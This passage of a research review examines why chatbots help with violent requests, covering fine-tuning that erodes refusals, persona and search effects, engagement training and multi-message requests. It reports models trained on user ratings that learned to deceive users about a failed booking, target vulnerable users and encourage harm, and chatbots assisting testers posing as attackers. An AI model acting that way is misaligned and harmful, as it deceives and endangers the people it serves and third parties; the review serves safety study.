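The two teams scored answers differently, and Guo and colleagues used harsher training settings, so the higher figures for the newer models don't mean that newer models are more fragile. The Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained also fell from 69% to 55% on a general knowledge test, a drop any developer would notice. Qwen's score fell by only about five points, but its refusals collapsed too.

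Guo and colleagues also gave some copies extra safety training until those copies answered none of the harmful test requests. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, the same copies gave harmful answers between 60% and 86% of the time. A refusal test therefore can't measure how much further training it would take to undo the refusals.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with keeping it safe. A later theory was that the damage comes from a few examples that happen to change the model in exactly the way that makes it less safe. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the ordinary examples that should conflict least with safety. In one comparison, harmful answers fell from 83% to 54%, so the choice of examples matters, but avoiding the worst ones doesn't solve the problem.

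Their own explanation is that the weakened models still detect the danger but no longer act on it. A model processes a request in successive layers. In the weakened models, they found that a signal for refusal still built up across these layers, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it. Copying the activity of the final layer from an intact model into a weakened one almost completely restored the preference for refusing. Starting the reply with an apology cut harmful answers from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in another.

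*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found something similar in a model's written reasoning. After training on harmless mathematics, the model often wrote at first that a request was harmful, then treated it as less and less serious, and then complied. In both studies, models could identify a request as harmful and still answer it. The same could be true of products that hedge and then comply, such as Copilot, but neither study tested one.

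In experiments by Guo and colleagues, just ten safety examples restored full refusal after training on 100 ordinary examples had weakened it, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Limiting how much of the model the new training could change also helped. With that limit, Llama's harmful answers stayed at 2.4% after 100 ordinary examples, but still reached 45% after 5,000.

Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed safety examples into the new training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers dropped from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. Increasing the number of safety examples from 500 to 1,000 didn't help.

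*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that protects the parts of the model involved in refusing. When models learned school mathematics, this method preserved safety much better than ordinary training did. It can also reduce ability. In a harder test with harmful training data, the protected Qwen model scored 64% on the mathematics problems, compared with 73% after ordinary training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models still refuse harmful requests when developers reward correct solutions to checkable problems instead of training the model to imitate sample answers. The training method may therefore affect safety as much as the subject does.

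This evidence supports the claim that training a model to be useful can cause it to help with harm. It is less clear that the focus on usefulness is the cause. Every example in Alpaca and Dolly shows a request followed by an answer, so training on them gave the models practice at complying and also changed them from their original state. A fair control would change a model just as much, using data in which nobody complies with anything. If refusals also fell sharply there, the cause would be that safety training is fragile, rather than that the model had learned to be helpful.

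A company that retests its model after each round of training will see any loss of refusals and can probably repair it. The risk is greatest for a business that adapts someone else's model and assumes it still refuses the same requests.

### Training with written principles and policies

The large laboratories now write down how they want their chatbots to behave and use the text in training. Developers still use sample answers and ratings, but the large laboratories no longer rely mainly on workers' instincts about harm or on stock refusals.

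*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices train the reward model for harmlessness. People still rate helpfulness. Unlike the 2022 "hostage negotiator" data, these comparisons reward the better answer and not just avoidance of the worse one, so they can favour a reply that explains its objections.

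OpenAI's method for its o1 and o3 models, called deliberative alignment, teaches the model to reason about the policy itself. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the developer first gives a model the request and the relevant policy, and asks it to consult the policy before answering. A second model discards the unsafe results. The developer then removes the policy from the request and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, the developer rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

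This may be one reason o3 resisted plainly harmful requests much better than GPT-4o in Anthropic's 2025 tests. But o3 also reasons at length before replying, which could have helped by itself.

With safe completions, the model still reasons about the policy, but it learns to use that reasoning to choose among three kinds of reply: a full answer when the request is harmless, a general answer without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative when no safe answer is possible. The reward depends on how safe and useful the reply is, rather than on whether the model correctly complied or refused.

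*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trains a model to judge finished answers against a safety specification before any reward training, in the hope that learning to spot bad answers will help it understand the specification better than only copying good ones would.

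Training with stock refusals teaches a model to recognise a type of request, while training with principles teaches it to compare answers. Policy reasoning teaches it to apply a rule, and safe completions teach it to control what the reply contains.

### What safe completions gained and cost

OpenAI's test of safe-completion training was unusually well controlled. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model from the same starting point, with the same amount of safety training and the same other data, but taught one to refuse or comply and the other to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those two models differ in many other ways.

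Researchers graded four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer and slightly more useful. GPT-5 Thinking's replies to these requests were safe nine percentage points more often than o3's, but only part of that gain can safely be credited to safe-completion training.

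OpenAI also had outside reviewers compare replies to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour. The reviewers didn't see the company's policy and used their own judgement:

| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

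Unsafe replies were also less severe. Reviewers in the controlled comparison rated a third fewer replies as clearly unsafe. On requests about dangerous biology, 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

Helpfulness rose most on openly malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale nearly guaranteed this result, because a flat refusal gets the lowest mark by definition and any refusal that includes safety advice counts as an improvement.

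In the controlled comparison, however, the version with safe completions did slightly worse on malicious requests involving illegal behaviour, the category most likely to include help with an attack. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably less severe. These are the company's own tests, and even the outside reviewers judged requests that OpenAI had selected.

A few months after GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT helped CCDH's testers in 61% of its replies, and it was very probably running a model trained this way. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings, because the gains Yuan and colleagues report are mostly in handling content well when the user's purpose is unclear, and CCDH's testers had made theirs obvious.

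### Can compliance training explain the gap between chatbots?

Every major developer trains its models to be helpful, including Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude refused most often. Nearly three-quarters of the choices that Anthropic collected for its 2022 experiments were about helpfulness. Compliance training is therefore a good explanation for why chatbots can comply with violent requests, but by itself it doesn't explain well why Claude did so less often than Perplexity.

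The best evidence on differences between developers comes from Kim and Kim. They gave the same 256 safety examples to basic models from four companies, before any of the companies' own post-training, and compared the results with the chat versions that the companies had released. These are the figures for the copies trained on reasons alone. The ranges cover two sets of blunt harmful requests, and the harmless questions come from XSTest:

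| Model | Harmful requests answered: same examples | Harmful requests answered: released version | Harmless questions answered: same examples | Harmless questions answered: released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 2–6% | 4–7% | 71% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0–3% | 3–4% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 13–25% | 65% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 4–6% | 69–78% | 75% | 96% |

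After the same post-training, the four models behaved almost alike. Large differences appeared only in the versions that the companies had trained themselves. Most of the gap here must therefore come from post-training rather than from pretraining text or other differences between the base models.

The released Mistral model was more willing to answer than the other three and also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On the first set of harmful requests, its d′, which measures this ability, is about 1.3, compared with about 2.5 or 2.6 for the others. The 256 shared examples raise Mistral's d′ to 2.4. On the second set, the other three models' scores vary more, but the released Mistral model's is again clearly the lowest. If the company had only chosen a more permissive threshold for refusing, the refusal rate would have fallen without the model losing so much of its ability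 to tell requests apart.

That fits Mistral's place near the bottom of the direct tests. It also means that a few hundred examples would have greatly changed how this small model handled blunt requests, and that Mistral is unlikely to have left them out for lack of know-how. The experiment can't show whether Mistral judged the examples unnecessary, disliked their side effects or had other priorities.

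It also cannot distinguish too much compliance training from too little safety training. The log-odds formula depends only on the difference between the rewards for refusing and answering, so raising the reward for answering has the same effect as lowering the reward for refusing by the same amount. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep the safety data fixed and vary only the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed in their mixture experiment, so adding helpfulness data always meant removing safety data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* comes closer because its developers added ordinary data back to a fixed set of refusals, but they were trying to correct over-refusal in a very small model.

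The experiments show that the amount, variety and target of safety training all matter, and developers could differ on each. A model may be trained on too few examples, on examples that cover only the most familiar requests, or on examples that teach it to react to a request's wording instead of its purpose. Any of these could lead it to help with a violent request, even if its developer wanted engagement no more than other developers did.

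The kind of request that safety training targets probably matters most for CCDH's results. The experiments that used measured amounts of safety data mostly relied on single, openly harmful requests, whereas CCDH's testers revealed their purpose first and asked ordinary questions later. Researchers could cheaply test how much this difference matters by training one copy of a model on openly harmful requests and another on the same number of conversations in which the purpose comes first, then running CCDH's scripts on both.

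Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to check which of these differences separates the ten products. Bianchi and colleagues couldn't study the safety training of Llama 2 or ChatGPT for this reason. Yuan and colleagues publish their reward formula and say that their two versions received equal amounts of safety training, but not how much. The most useful missing figures, none of which would help an attacker much, are the share of safety examples in the final mixture, the share that are long conversations, and how heavily the developer rewards an answer compared with a justified refusal.

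## Experiments and comparisons on engagement

A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot can reward the model directly for good ratings or long conversations, train it to sound warm and agreeable, or design the product so that users grow attached to it. Ahmed's phrase "maximize engagement" covers all three, but they change different things. A model can be warm even if nobody has optimised it for time spent, and an app can send reminders whatever model it runs on.

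Experiments show fairly clearly that optimizing a model for approval can lead it to flatter and manipulate people. There is much less evidence that this makes it refuse fewer violent requests.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early experiment the company ran on its own users. The researchers further trained GPT-J, an open model, on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a smaller model on past conversations to predict whether a user would write again after a given reply. For each message, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in the early tests, and the app sent the one that the smaller model scored highest.

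In live tests, adding the scoring model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The paper also reports star ratings and requests for a new reply, but no measure of harm. The experiment therefore shows that the method works commercially, but not how it affects refusals.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a violent request 80% of the time, and its app generates four drafts and shows the one a scoring model rates highest. If the scoring model always prefers an answer to a refusal, the user gets a refusal only when all four drafts are refusals, which happens 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. For a chatbot that refuses 95% of the time, the rate would drop to 81%. The chatbot's own training wouldn't have changed, so researchers who tested the model without the app would miss the effect.

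A real scoring model wouldn't always score the answer higher than a refusal, since Kireyev often found no clear effect of refusals on whether users kept writing. The wording of a refusal may matter too. For a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, terse refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. If that difference is real, a company could recover some of the lost engagement by writing longer refusals, without refusing less often.

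### Training on thumbs-up

Developers can also train models to earn high ratings from users, which is tempting because the ratings are free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

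In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as commit violence, steal or take drugs, and who rated it highly when it supported them. At first it almost always responded properly, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users and offering advice on going ahead. In another setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

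The therapist setting comes closest to directly testing Ahmed's claim, because a user wants to hurt someone and the model learns to approve. But the main results combine violence with theft and drug use, and they measure encouragement, not refusals of practical requests such as those in CCDH's test. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward support for harm, so the experiment shows what a model learns from such ratings but not how often real people give them.

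Williams and colleagues partly answered that objection by making most of the simulated users sensible. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while still giving the rest proper advice. A model like this could easily pass a general test. If a tester posed as 72 users drawn at random from that population, there would be about a 23% chance that none of them was vulnerable. CCDH's testers, who posed as distressed 13-year-olds, would have been more likely to trigger the behaviour. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly didn't detect it.

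In Williams and colleagues' experiment, general safety examples made little difference to the therapist chatbot, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But in Kim and Kim's experiment, 256 examples were enough to make small models refuse most blunt requests. The results probably differ because Williams and colleagues' users rewarded the harmful behaviour again in every round.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling. The researchers found similar problems when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. The risk also exists outside simulations. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

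### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for writing text that an audience preferred to a rival's. Two small models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

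With that variant, the Alibaba model's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For Meta's model, that share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% on the same task. Real people also preferred the sales pitches Meta's model wrote after training in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated audiences.

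The paper's abstract also reports a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, but this is less relevant to violence than it sounds. On the Alibaba model, the share of posts that encouraged something unsafe rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, or about three extra posts in a test using 1,024 news articles. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Meta's model produced about four extra. El and Zou averaged three rounds of grading, but that only reduces inconsistency in the grader.

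In any case, these models were writing for an audience. Nobody asked them for help with an attack, so they had nothing to refuse.

### Warmth and refusals

Warmth is easier to isolate than engagement, because researchers can change the tone of a reply and try to keep its content the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the results.

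On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user sounded sad, and to 11 when the user had stated a false belief. To check whether extra training alone caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates rose by 3 points at most and sometimes fell.

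The warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. A model can therefore become more agreeable about facts without becoming more willing to help with harmful requests, at least when the harm is obvious.

AdvBench doesn't include conversations like CCDH's, in which someone talks about revenge and later asks for a map. The warm models made the most factual errors when users sounded sad, and CCDH's testers began by showing distress, so warmth might matter more in those conversations. Running CCDH's scripts on the original and warm versions of each model would be an easy way to test this.

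Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also measured refusals and got a less clear result. They trained four small models on replies made warmer in much the same way. As a remedy, they also tried rewriting the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and making the replies warm and calming. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

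| Model | Before training | After warm replies | After blunt users and calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 36% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 56% | 28% |

Ordinary warmth training made two models refuse less and two refuse more. The Llama model had almost no safety training to lose, which helps explain why its refusal rate could only rise. A second test, which included common ways around safeguards, was also inconclusive. The share of requests that Qwen didn't refuse fell from 78% to 32% on that test, although it had risen on the first.

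The scoring makes these numbers harder to trust. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry". Warmth training changes that sort of language, so a model that says "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then helps could count as having refused. Cheung and Yang also had no version trained on the original conversations, so some of the change may come from further training in general, which Qi and colleagues had already shown can weaken refusals.

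The remedy did better than ordinary warmth training on all four models in the first test, and the replies still scored as warmer than before training. The improvement may be partly due to the instructions for writing the calming replies, which said to refuse harmful requests when needed. But when the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, the models still refused more than the ordinary warm versions, so practice with disagreeable users seems to help by itself.

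A friendly manner evidently doesn't have to make a chatbot refuse less often. Anthropic also aims for a warm relationship between Claude and its users, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, and Claude refused CCDH's testers more often than any other product.

### Products built for attachment

Companion apps involve design choices that have little to do with how the developer trained the model. Kireyev describes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which people stayed longer when an app answered their goodbye with an emotionally manipulative reply. A company that measures only time spent therefore has a reason to keep such replies.

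In *No license required*, written for two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held an open-ended conversation with each of five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI, posing as a user unhappy with an antidepressant. The characters at first discouraged the user from stopping the medicine abruptly. Two later supported coming off it under the chatbot's supervision and supplied a personal plan, and one of those told the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. They also point to features that may prolong use, such as emails that invite people back and a screen that looks like ordinary messaging but has no timestamps.

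Five conversations can show that this happens but not how often. They also can't show that the companion design caused it, because nobody had the same conversations with a general assistant. ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations too, so the decline may have more to do with the length of the conversations than with the design.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. They reached the models through a programming interface, without system prompts, and included no companion apps. In each conversation, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined the chatbot's suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

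Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted after the user declined. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the suggestion at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it through nearly all ten of the user's refusals. Chatbots that gave up sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support. The correlation between the rankings for persistence and for this behavior was −0.80, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.

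This result fits compliance training about as well as it fits engagement. The behavior may be an attempt to make the chatbot indispensable, but the first scripted refusal stated that the user would rather keep talking to the chatbot. A model trained to do what people ask would agree to that even if its developer had no interest in holding anyone's attention. The evidence is also limited because nine of the 17 chatbots came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and models from one company tend to behave alike.

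It is also unclear whether the more persistent chatbots did better. After the user first declined help, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2% of its replies. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues say the right amount of persistence remains unknown.

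The study compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five. Persistence fell most in the two OpenAI lines, by about half. This may be because developers increasingly want to keep users talking, or because they are trying to stop chatbots from repeating crisis numbers to people who have already declined them. The results don't show which explanation is right.

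### What carries over to violence

Hengesbach and Winters studied health advice, and Nepal and colleagues studied suicide. In a conversation about suicide, keeping the user company is at least arguably a form of care, and a chatbot that stops mentioning a crisis line hasn't supplied anything dangerous. But when a user is planning an attack, the danger comes largely from what the chatbot supplies, and someone else is at risk.

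If chatbots that cast themselves as the user's support were also the ones that helped attackers, the same developers should do badly on both tests. The overlap is small, but it doesn't look like that:

| Developer's chatbots | Helped CCDH's testers, late 2025 | Urged outside help after the user declined it, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 31% | 3–20% of replies |
| ChatGPT (default model) | 61% | 43% |
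| Gemini | Over 50% | 44–100% |
| DeepSeek | Over 50% | 19% |

Claude was the least willing to help with violence, but it was also among the quickest to stop urging users to seek outside help. Gemini showed nearly the opposite pattern. The companies had replaced their models between the two tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is evidence against treating a chatbot's tendency to build attachment and its willingness to help attackers as one trait.

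The uniform first reply is more informative. All eight companies' chatbots told the user to talk to someone else almost every time, which a company that cared only about attention would have little reason to want. Some of those companies' models are permissive in other respects. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, and several families have sued over suicides. Commercial pressure evidently doesn't prevent developers from training a safe response when they have a strong enough reason to.

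Nepal and colleagues' change of subject also helps show whether chatbots take account of an earlier warning sign. During the harmless talk about history, chatbots suggested outside help again in 68% of the conversations that had begun with a stated intent to die and 40% of those that had begun with a passive wish to be dead. Many of these reminders may have come straight after the subject changed, when the earlier statement was easy to recall. Still, the models were using what the user had said earlier and taking into account how serious it was. CCDH's scripts required the same ability when the user moved from revenge to a school map.

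That ability ranged from 1% of conversations for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer may also have trained it for conversations about suicide but not for those about violence.

### How far engagement explains the gap

Williams and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that a company could make a chatbot approve of violence by training it to get good ratings. It doesn't show that rewarding engagement makes a chatbot refuse fewer practical violent requests, and neither do the other experiments. Those that rewarded approval or attention didn't count refusals, and the two that counted refusals trained chatbots to be warm.

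Even the therapist setting does not separate engagement from compliance. Its users gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported what they wanted to do, so rewarding it for pleasing them was almost the same as rewarding it for going along with them. Engagement can be separated from compliance only when people come back for some other reason, for instance because a chatbot is funny or remembers their birthday.

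The engagement explanation has the most trouble accounting for Perplexity, which helped CCDH's testers every time although it has no characters and doesn't pretend to be a friend. The Mistral model that wrote every abusive message Lyu and colleagues requested wasn't part of a companion app either. Perplexity and Anthropic both want people to return, so that motive can't explain why their chatbots differ.

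Engagement is more convincing as an explanation of encouragement, which CCDH's testers got only from Character.AI. In the therapist setting, too, the chatbot's approval of the user's plan changed first.

A better test would start with copies of one safety-trained model. Researchers would train some copies to increase return visits and give others the same amount of training towards a neutral goal, such as shorter replies. They would then run CCDH's scripts on all the copies, with and without the warning signs. Companies could measure return visits among their own users. The most direct experiment would vary how often a live product refuses, but this raises an ethical problem because, as Kireyev points out, the company would be deliberately answering risky requests it would otherwise decline. Simulated users avoid that problem, but the results would then depend on researchers' assumptions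 about what makes real people return.

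## Experiments on the product around the model

At least four of the ten products in CCDH's test relied partly or wholly on models that other companies had built. This allows a rough natural experiment. If the same model refuses at different rates in two apps, something about the apps is probably responsible.

### Borrowed models in CCDH's test

Snap built My AI with OpenAI's GPT technology, according to Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*. Fortune (2023) described the chatbot at launch as a more restricted version of ChatGPT, because Snap had designed it to follow Snapchat's safety guidelines. Snap later added Google's Gemini, which MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'* calls a move away from using OpenAI's models alone. *Gemini in Snapchat My AI chatbot* (Scritchfield, 2024) reports that Snap wanted Gemini particularly because it can handle images,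 audio and video as well as text. OpenAI's model may therefore have kept answering written questions, but it is unclear which model answered CCDH's testers.

Microsoft's *Copilot Release Notes* (2025) announced that GPT-5 was available in Copilot from August 2025, the month it became ChatGPT's default model. Users had to select the Smart Mode setting to get it, so a tester who didn't might have reached an older model.

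Perplexity told subscribers in 2025 that it had built its in-house model, Sonar, on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it to work with its search engine. Subscribers could also choose models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The default model is harder to identify. Gomez says only, in the help page *What is Perplexity's default language model*, that the company had tuned it for quick searches and browsing. Replika combines scripted dialogue with its own and other companies' models but doesn't name the models, so nobody can match its result to another app's.

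My AI refused 54% of the time, compared with at most 39% for ChatGPT and less than half for Gemini. It refused more often than the app of whichever company's model it was using, which suggests that Snap's restrictions made a difference. Perplexity never refused, although a smaller Llama 3.1 model had the lowest compliance rate of the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested directly.

Neither comparison proves that the product caused the difference. The gap between My AI and ChatGPT could be as small as 15 points, which is within the margin of error of about 16 points, even if every reply is independent. Snap may also have licensed a different version of the model, and the accounts may have given different ages. Meta's own chatbot helped almost as often as Perplexity, so Perplexity's permissiveness may have come from the Llama models rather than its search tool. Perplexity had also trained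 Sonar further, and Qi and colleagues found that even further training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

Copilot and ChatGPT are the closest match, and both helped more than half the time. CCDH's key findings give no exact figure for Copilot, so their rates could still have differed substantially.

A Perplexity subscriber could have run a much better test by selecting Claude from the menu of models, running CCDH's scripts, and repeating them in Claude's own app with the same version of the model. Nobody seems to have done this, so the best evidence on each part of a product comes from laboratory experiments.

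### Instructions and assigned characters

An operator can use the system prompt to make a model stricter. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling a model to act as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusal rate on all three sets of harmful requests, with the largest gain from 53.2% to 70.9%. Lyu and colleagues' more specific preamble had a far bigger effect.

Other roles have the opposite effect. The researchers behind *PersonaHate* (2026) wanted examples of hateful text for studying hate speech, and most models wouldn't write them. They sent each of three models 3,400 requests with an assigned character and 3,400 without one:

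| Model | Refused without a character | Refused with a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I apologize". A model that refused in character might not have used any of them, so the real drop may be smaller than measured. Even so, the same change reduced measured refusals by 67 points in one model and 12 in another. A company that builds a role-playing app can't assume that a model's usual refusal rate will hold in the app, and two companies that write identical instructions may get very different results if they use different models.

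Characters can also make a model worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the boss from *The Office*, and tested them on XSTest, a set of unsafe and harmless questions. At the start of a conversation, the models answered more of the unsafe questions and refused more of the harmless ones when playing a character than when not. Greater permissiveness alone would not explain this, because it should have reduced refusals of harmless questions too.

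Some of the answers to unsafe questions were not dangerous. When asked about shooting a politician, one model playing the *Office* boss answered as if the question were about exposing the politician's failings. This counts as a failure to refuse, even though the answer didn't help with the shooting. But a model playing the vampire gave a real answer to a question about hurting someone.

These results make it more plausible that role-play contributed to Character.AI's encouragement of violence. According to Gizmodo, CCDH's testers were talking to a character from the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Repeating the testers' scripts on Character.AI's model without the character would show how much of the encouragement came from the role-play.

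### Adding web search

Search can make a chatbot more accurate but also less safe, even when the documents come from a respectable source. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, and unsafe answers rose sharply, from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama 3 8B.

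Dangerous documents explain only a small part of this. More than four-fifths of Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies came after searches that returned no harmful answer, which made up about 95% of all searches. With safe documents, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 11.4% of the time, up from 3.6% without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers. Some models had used harmless material for harmful ends, such as turning an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. Others had added dangerous details from their training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training didn't prepare the models for requests to summarise sources. That would be another case of mismatched generalisation, but the experiment changed both the instructions and the documents,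 so it can't fully separate their effects.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let models decide for themselves when to search. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open-weight models on two sets of harmful requests. These are the average refusal rates across the five models, using one of their two web-search systems:

| Set-up | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
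| No search | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% |
| Open web | 78% | 61% |
| Open web with safety instructions | 86% | 70% |

Moving from Wikipedia to the open web made little further difference on average. The safety instructions told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. They helped, but recovered only about two-fifths of the lost refusals.

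A third experiment is especially relevant to Perplexity, which also trained models to search. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests. Giving the model a search tool raised the share of harmful answers from 14% to 27%. Then training it to answer factual questions correctly using search raised the share to 36%. The training rewarded only accuracy, so a company could produce this effect without trying to increase engagement.

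Zhan and colleagues also trained a version with rewards for accuracy and safety and a penalty for unsafe search queries. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 0.2%, and it did as well on factual questions as the version trained only for accuracy. The researchers used the same model to reward safe answers during training and to grade answers afterwards, which may make the result look better than it is. The safer version also searched on only about 5% of the harmful requests, down from 69%, so it had partly learned to avoid the search tool.

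Newer work partly contradicts earlier explanations of why search does harm. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open-weight models three kinds of documents: some that contained the answer to a harmful question, some on the same subject without the answer, and some on unrelated subjects such as gardening. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on the same subject but lacked the answer, three of the models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Qwen2.5 7B was the clear exception and still gave many more harmful answers than it did without documents.

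This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' view that the damage depends little on what the search returns. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers label documents. An and colleagues used other models to decide which documents were safe, and a document labeled safe could still help someone with a harmful purpose.

CCDH's practical questions are most like the case where the document contains the answer, because a search will often return the map or address itself. Search therefore probably contributed to Perplexity's score, but it can't fully explain it, since ChatGPT can also search the web and gave less help.

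### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot gives a crisis line number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens or how long it takes.

A model can become safer as a conversation gets longer. In the experiment with fictional characters, Luz de Araujo and colleagues continued the conversations for more than 100 exchanges, longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection. The models gradually fell out of character and refused more of the unsafe questions, until they behaved much as they would have without a character. At the start, the model playing the vampire answered the question about hurting someone, but after 102 exchanges it refused.

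Those conversations consisted of interview questions and everyday tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, and did not lead up to a harmful request, whereas OpenAI was describing people who stay on one painful subject. A conversation's content seems to matter more than its length. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that long, irrelevant documents led to the fewest harmful answers, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information.

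Conversation length can't explain CCDH's results. Each conversation had only four messages, according to Gizmodo, so the safeguards had no time to weaken. The chatbots only had to connect the last two messages, which asked for help, with the first two.

### Requests spread over several messages

A filter that checks one message at a time can't connect one message to another. Suppose a family's chatbot has a filter to stop Maria from finding out about her surprise party. She asks which evening her husband has booked a babysitter, which friends are busy that evening, and what the bakery is making for the family. The filter allows all three questions because each is ordinary on its own, but together the answers reveal the party.

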